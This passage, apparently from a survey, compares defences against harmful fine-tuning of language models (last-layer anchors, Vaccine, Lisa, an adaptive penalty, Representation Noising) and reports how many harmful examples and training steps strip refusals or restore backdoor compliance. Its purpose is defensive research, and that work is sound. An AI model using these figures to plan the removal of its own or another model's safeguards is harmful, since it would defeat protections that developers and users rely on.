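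Requiring more training could still prevent accidental damage or deter an attacker with little skill or hardware, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues recommend the approach only for those purposes. They extend their conclusion to every method that works by slowing convergence. The proof applies less well to filtering pretraining data, because it concerns models that already compute the right function in an inconvenient form, and rearranging the weights can't supply knowledge that a model never learned.

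### Defences that control the training

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can add a safeguard to every step. Mixing refusals into the customer's data is one example. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, instead fix the model's state at its last layer, just before it chooses a token. They record this state in the aligned model for a few dangerous requests, called anchors, and then fine-tune with the loss

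loss on the customer's data + λ × (average squared change in the anchors' final states)

They chose the last layer after finding that looser constraints only delayed the collapse. In one test, they kept the weights within a small distance of their original values during harmful training. The share of harmful answers rose from 8% at step 60 to 73% at step 600, although the distance barely changed. The constraint would have appeared to work if the test had stopped at step 60. Even a rank-1 adapter with one of its two matrices frozen at random values restored harmful answers in every trial, which supports the earlier conclusion that a very small adapter is enough.

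In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B was trained for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, mostly from a benign classification task. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after training with four different numbers of harmful examples among the 1,000.

| Method | 50 harmful | 100 harmful | 200 harmful | 300 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Vaccine | 58.7 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 69.2 |
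| Lisa (limits weight changes) | 52.0 | 52.5 | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| Penalty on output tokens | 21.5 | 25.9 | 29.9 | 33.3 |
| Last-layer anchors | 4.1 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 7.3 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, 50 harmful examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers close to its plateau. The anchors kept that rate below 10% even with 300 harmful examples, with almost no loss of accuracy on the benign task. With 100 harmful examples, a single anchor lowered the rate from 67.8% to about 6%. In a longer test, the protection lasted for 50 epochs, while several other defences let the rate rise above 30% within 10. Every run in the table used the same learning rate, so the results show resistance to more harmful examples and longer training, but not to a higher learning rate.

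Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. With their adaptive penalty, which tightens on high-risk batches, the attack success rate was between 1.7% and 9.1%, compared with 96% to 97% after ordinary fine-tuning. With Vaccine it was 86% to 89%, and with Lisa 63% to 69%. Lu and colleagues also found that these two defences prevent little of the damage. The adaptive penalty was weaker against backdoors. In the worst case, Qwen2.5 3B still complied with 18% of requests that contained the trigger, compared with 90% without the defence.

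### How far the curve has moved

For models with public weights, the measured increases in training steps are small once the learning rate is high enough for ordinary training to work quickly. At the three higher rates in the hazardous-knowledge test, Representation Noising multiplied the number of steps needed by 1.2 to 1.7 compared with only removing the knowledge, and TAR multiplied it by about 3 to 4. These defences added between 7 and 93 steps. Filtering the pretraining data multiplied the number by about 6 at the highest rate and by more than 20 at the only other rate with a result, though both figures are rough because the base models differed.

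Among methods for protecting refusals in public models, Representation Noising has the largest claimed effect, a more than tenfold increase in the number of harmful examples needed to remove them. Five repeat runs did not reproduce this increase at two of the three learning rates. A developer who releases weights therefore has little reason to assume that one of these methods would raise the number needed from dozens to thousands.

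The evidence is better where the provider controls the training. Last-layer anchors and the adaptive penalty both withstood 300 harmful examples repeated for 20 epochs, or roughly 640 and 760 steps respectively. For the anchors, this is at least six times the number of examples that brought the undefended model near its plateau. The flat results could mean that these methods lower the plateau or that they delay the collapse beyond 300 examples. Only training on more examples would distinguish the two.
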